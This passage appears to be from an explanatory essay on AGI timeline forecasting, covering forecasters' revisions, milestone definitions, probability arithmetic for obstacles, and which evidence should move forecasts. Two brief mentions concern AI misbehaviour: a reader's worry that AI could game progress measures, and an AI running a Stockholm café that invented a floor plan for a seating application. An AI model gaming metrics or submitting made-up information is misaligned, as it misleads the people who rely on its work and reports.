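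He had thought that much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs might give agents an eight-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by then. GPT-5's horizon was less than half as long. Progress was still somewhat faster than the historical average, but no model had brought a very large jump, and pretraining seemed to be producing smaller gains than before.

Greenblatt divided the remaining path into stages. If horizons doubled every 170 days, agents would take about four years to reach 80% success on month-long tasks. He expected AI to need about two more years to do all research engineering, and another three to 18 months to do the rest of the research. These stages would end between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits his estimate of a 45% chance by the start of 2033.

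By spring 2026, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, nearly double his earlier estimate for the same milestone and deadline (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). Several new models in a row had beaten his expectations, and agents were finishing software projects that would take a person months or even years. They could do this when a computer could easily check the result and the project needed few new ideas, because an agent could write its own tests and keep fixing the code until it passed. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such projects to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long.

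Where agents' work was easy to check, unreliability was therefore a much weaker obstacle than he had expected. Poor judgment still held agents back. When he asked them to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. He thought agents' judgment was improving substantially more slowly than their other skills, which partly explains why he didn't raise his estimate further.

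### Which milestone moved to 2034?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts several milestones separately. The dates below come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | Meaning | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Daniel Kokotajlo's even-odds date was late 2029 at the start of 2026 and mid-2028 in April |
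| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028 in August; all the forecasters expected it in 2027 by November |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, as of November |

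The last of these is the closest to AGI, though it sets a slightly higher bar.

Press reports have confused these milestones. In October 2026, Voss wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI date from 2027 to 2034. But 2034 was the new date for superintelligence, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which covered the revision in January. The 2027 date had been for AI that could write software by itself, which the project had moved to the early 2030s. The apparent seven-year delay therefore compares the old date for one milestone with the new date for another. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out and were now "a bit longer still". By October, the project had moved its dates earlier again.

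One reason for the April revision was that new models had stayed on METR's fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The lower requirement is a judgment that the trend can't confirm.

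METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November revision. Lifland and his colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even their most aggressive model forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance. Most of their simple extrapolations then put a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and one version of their full model gave a 50% chance of one by February 2027. These dates depend heavily on the 1.7 figure. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips caused much of the speedup, AI's own contribution is closer to 1.4. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so the waiting periods that companies and governments are discussing would have to be added.

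### Patel changes the order of events

In June 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032.

Kokotajlo replied that he and Patel agreed about nearly everything except learning, which he expected AI to manage by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI could write software better than people, research would speed up so much that discoveries that had seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the year. Patel rejected a similar argument that December.

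By November 2026, Patel had largely come to agree with Kokotajlo. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel expects AI at least as good as the top experts in every field to follow by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

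AI's results in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. AI had solved famous problems through persistence and by combining ideas from distant fields, with little sign that it could ask deep new questions. Patel thinks asking such questions matters less in AI research, because companies care mainly about whether a method makes models better, and a long search through plausible methods can find one that does.

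Patel still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, but no longer expects this to delay AI research. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of GPT-6, which can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that someone first has to define measures of progress that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel suggested measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game would measure the missing ability quite directly and show researchers whether a new learning method worked, but they would still have to think of the method.

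In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) doubts that faster engineering will supply such ideas. He expects AI to become superhuman at building and running large training systems within a few years, which would make experiments much easier but would not make the resulting models dramatically different. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives superintelligence a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil gives even odds of full automation by 2040. The two disagree mainly about how far AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data.

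### How reasoning models got round the pretraining slowdown

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were gaining less than they had hoped from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining had driven most of the progress since GPT-3, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected progress to slow until someone found a better way to pretrain models.

But OpenAI had already found another way to improve its models. In September it had released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. In December it demonstrated o3, whose test results far exceeded expectations. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5*, however, that the finished product was underwhelming after the demonstration. Even if returns from pretraining had fallen as much as the reports suggested, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster than before.

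Pretraining later recovered too. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, credits a new pretraining run with moving the best models about three months ahead of trend when Claude Mythos came out. Wiblin also points out that useful agents arrived at the end of 2025 with no visible progress on the obstacles people had named, such as continual learning. More computing power and reinforcement learning had made errors rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it yourself. Wiblin thinks this and other developments brought AGI about a year closer.

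The episode also shows how a breakthrough can lead people to expect too much. Reasoning models had removed one limit on progress in mathematics and code, but that was weak evidence about how soon AI would learn to run an office. Forecasters partly corrected for this in late 2025, when they lengthened their timelines.

### What forecasters got wrong

Some forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

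| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Apart from Cybench, the benchmark forecasts were fairly close to the actual results. But the respondents were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their survey forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other half, so predicting next year's test scores well is poor evidence that someone is right about AGI.

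*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes a broader comparison of 18 months of forecasts by different groups. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters on one panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026.

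Todd made the same mistake, predicting 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models had passed that score before 2026 began and reached 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20%. Small early gains on a hard test can therefore come shortly before very large ones.

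### Do the scores cover the missing abilities?

None of the forecasts above covers whether AI can learn a job over six months or choose a good research direction. RE-Bench, a test in the Epoch AI survey, looks more relevant because it consists of machine-learning problems. The best model scored 1.13, where 1 is the level of a human expert. But Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are unusually clean, with quick feedback, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can take over AI research.

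Todd's comparison includes one measure closer to real work, the share of work tasks people do with AI's help. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. But AI's help can be slight, and a person still has to do the rest. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it doesn't show which abilities AI has. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

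The scoring of *AI 2027* has the same weakness. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from benchmarks and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, the boost AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. In November, after METR's report, the project put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters' dates depend most on this effect, but it is also what they measure worst. Either it grew very quickly in 2026 or at least one of the estimates was far off.

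The record is good evidence against expecting test scores or revenue to stall, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will acquire the missing abilities.

### Turning an obstacle into a probability

A forecaster needs two estimates for each obstacle: the chance that it delays AGI at all, and how long the delay would be. If b is the chance of a delay and d its length in years, the chance of AGI by year t is

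P(t) = (1 − b) × F(t) + b × F(t − d)

F(t) is the chance of AGI by year t if the obstacle causes no delay. A forecaster who is unsure of the delay, d, can average the results for several values of d, giving likelier values more weight.

Suppose that without a certain obstacle AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 75% by 2035 and 85% by 2040, and that the obstacle would delay it by five years.

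| AGI by | Obstacle causes no delay | 40% chance of the delay | Delay is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| 2035 | 75% | 65% | 50% |
| 2040 | 85% | 81% | 75% |

A 40% chance of a five-year delay moves the date by which AGI is 50% likely from 2030 to about 2033. It has much less effect on the chance of AGI by 2040, because the delay would probably be over by then.

The table also shows how far the forecast should move when the obstacle goes away. A forecaster in the middle column who learns that it won't cause a delay should raise the chance of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 50%. Someone who had been certain of the delay has to raise it from 0% to 50%. If the forecaster in the middle column learns instead that the delay is coming, the chance falls from 30% to zero. Before the news, that forecast has a 60% chance of rising 20 points and a 40% chance of falling 30, so the expected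 change is zero. Anyone who expects next month's news to make their forecast for AGI earlier should therefore change the forecast now.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks many people were too slow to shorten their forecasts. They did so after METR's report, although the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from Don't Worry About the Vase, says that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

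### Combining several obstacles

Suppose three obstacles stand between today's AI and AGI, and researchers have a 70% chance of clearing each one by 2030. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of clearing all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If a single discovery would clear all three and nothing else would clear any, the chance is 70%.

Real obstacles are probably partly linked. Kokotajlo expects limits such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI automates research, so the chances of overcoming them would depend on the same event. Suppose automated research has an even chance of arriving by 2030. If it does, researchers have a 95% chance of clearing each of three obstacles, and if it doesn't, they have a 45% chance. Overall, they have a 70% chance of clearing each obstacle but a 47% chance of clearing all three.

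Delays can also overlap. Three obstacles that take three, two and two years to clear cause a seven-year delay if researchers must clear them one at a time, but only a three-year delay if different teams work on them at once. Greenblatt's stages come one after another, so he was right to add them up. But better chips and a better way for models to learn can arrive in either order, so their delays may overlap.

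### Why a longer list can mislead

If ten independent obstacles each have a 90% chance of being overcome by 2030, the chance that all ten will be is only 35%. A forecaster can therefore make AGI look unlikely just by listing the same problem several times in different words. "Models repeat their mistakes", "models ignore old feedback" and "models don't improve with practice" may all describe the same missing ability to learn.

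People who list obstacles also tend to leave out the ways around them. In 2024 a forecaster might have given a 60% chance that pretraining would stall, but a stall could seriously delay progress only if every alternative failed too. If the chance of that was 40%, the chance of a serious delay was 24%. Some obstacles may not matter at all, such as poor physical skills when the milestone is AI that does research.

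A short list of obstacles can also mislead, because it leaves out any that its author hasn't thought of. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander deals with this by giving a range of dates and treating the obstacles as reasons for the later ones. He puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A shortage of computing power or a failure to solve continual learning could push the date back, and some of the probability after 2045 covers the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

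Alexander forecasts adoption separately. He sees an even chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do them. So if there is an even chance that AI could do the work by 2034, the chance that it will be doing most of it by then is much lower.

### When computing power builds up behind an obstacle

An obstacle can delay an advance and also make it more sudden. If a missing idea holds progress back for three years while computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, companies will have about 16 times as much computing power (2.5³) when the idea arrives. They could run 16 times as many copies of the new system as they could have three years earlier, or train it with 16 times as much computing power. Without the obstacle, these increases would have been spread over the three years.

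Learning on the job may be an obstacle of this kind. In 2025 Patel expected a "huge discontinuity" in what models are worth once someone solves it, and Greenblatt replied with a rough calculation. A human brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people, with about as much computing power as a brain, could therefore become vastly superhuman on chips that companies already had. Greenblatt added that learning so efficiently might take far more computing power than a brain uses, which would make the jump smaller.

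The build-up also depends on companies continuing to buy chips. If investors lost patience during three years of slow progress and growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, companies would have about 3.4 times their starting computing power when the idea arrived, instead of 16 times. The idea may arrive in pieces, as Patel expects with continual learning, which would spread the gains out and give people some warning.

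A long delay could also run into the limits on money, chips and power expected around 2030. Patel wrote in 2025 that these limits would make the chance of AGI in any given year fall sharply after 2030. If he is right, an obstacle that lasts until 2031 could delay AGI by more than the time it takes to overcome the obstacle, because computing power would grow more slowly during the research that follows. A period of slow progress could therefore be followed soon by a sudden advance, or by a much longer wait.

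### Which evidence should move a forecast?

An observation should change a forecast only if it was more likely on one view of the future than on another. In July 2026 Wiblin called METR's time horizons impressive but didn't change the forecast, because the horizons had doubled every four months, as expected. METR's report on Anthropic was different because the AI Futures Project had considered such a result very unlikely.

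How far a forecast should move also depends on how trustworthy the observation is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the view that AI research is about to accelerate enormously, and that a report like METR's would appear 30% of the time if that view is right and 3% of the time if it is wrong. The report is ten times as likely if the view is right, so the odds in favour of the view rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of 71%. But if flawed data would produce the same report 20% of the time even when the view is wrong, the probability rises only to 27%. For this reason, Anthropic's redactions should limit how far METR's report moves anyone's forecast.

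Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shortened his forecast after seeing evidence about AI creativity, which he had named as the key uncertainty. In May 2026, he gave a 60% chance that an AI system would train a stronger successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by 2027 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, 2026). By October, he thought 2027 was more likely than 2028, citing creative-looking results in mathematics and a new test called TasteVal (NDTV, *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027*, 2026).

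TasteVal compares models with 24 human experts on eight AI development tasks, such as preparing training data. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of the cost, and the measured skill had been doubling roughly every three months. This is good evidence that models are learning to design experiments and interpret results. But TasteVal doesn't test choosing which problem to work on, and on the TASTE benchmark, newer models agree with experts' choices no more often than chance. Clark had reason to move his date, but TasteVal covers only part of the obstacle he had named.

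The most useful observations concern whole pieces of work, because test scores can rise for years without them:

| Obstacle | Evidence for an earlier date | Evidence for a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Research directions chosen by AI lead to better models as often as those chosen by senior staff | Test scores keep rising, but staff still reject most of AI's proposals |
| Reliability | Agents finish 99% of ordinary, unscreened requests | Agents succeed at longer tasks but keep failing at a fifth of short ones |
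| Learning on the job | An agent improves as much in six months as a new employee | Stronger models still capture only about a quarter of the possible gain from experience |
| Computing power for experiments | Progress stays fast when a company's supply of research chips stops growing | Agents prepare many more experiments, but models improve no faster |

Wiblin pays particular attention to businesses run by AI systems. The company Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas and arranged the electricity. It also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Many human owners fail too, so one café proves little, but Wiblin would change the forecast substantially if AI-run businesses began to compete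 successfully with human-run ones.
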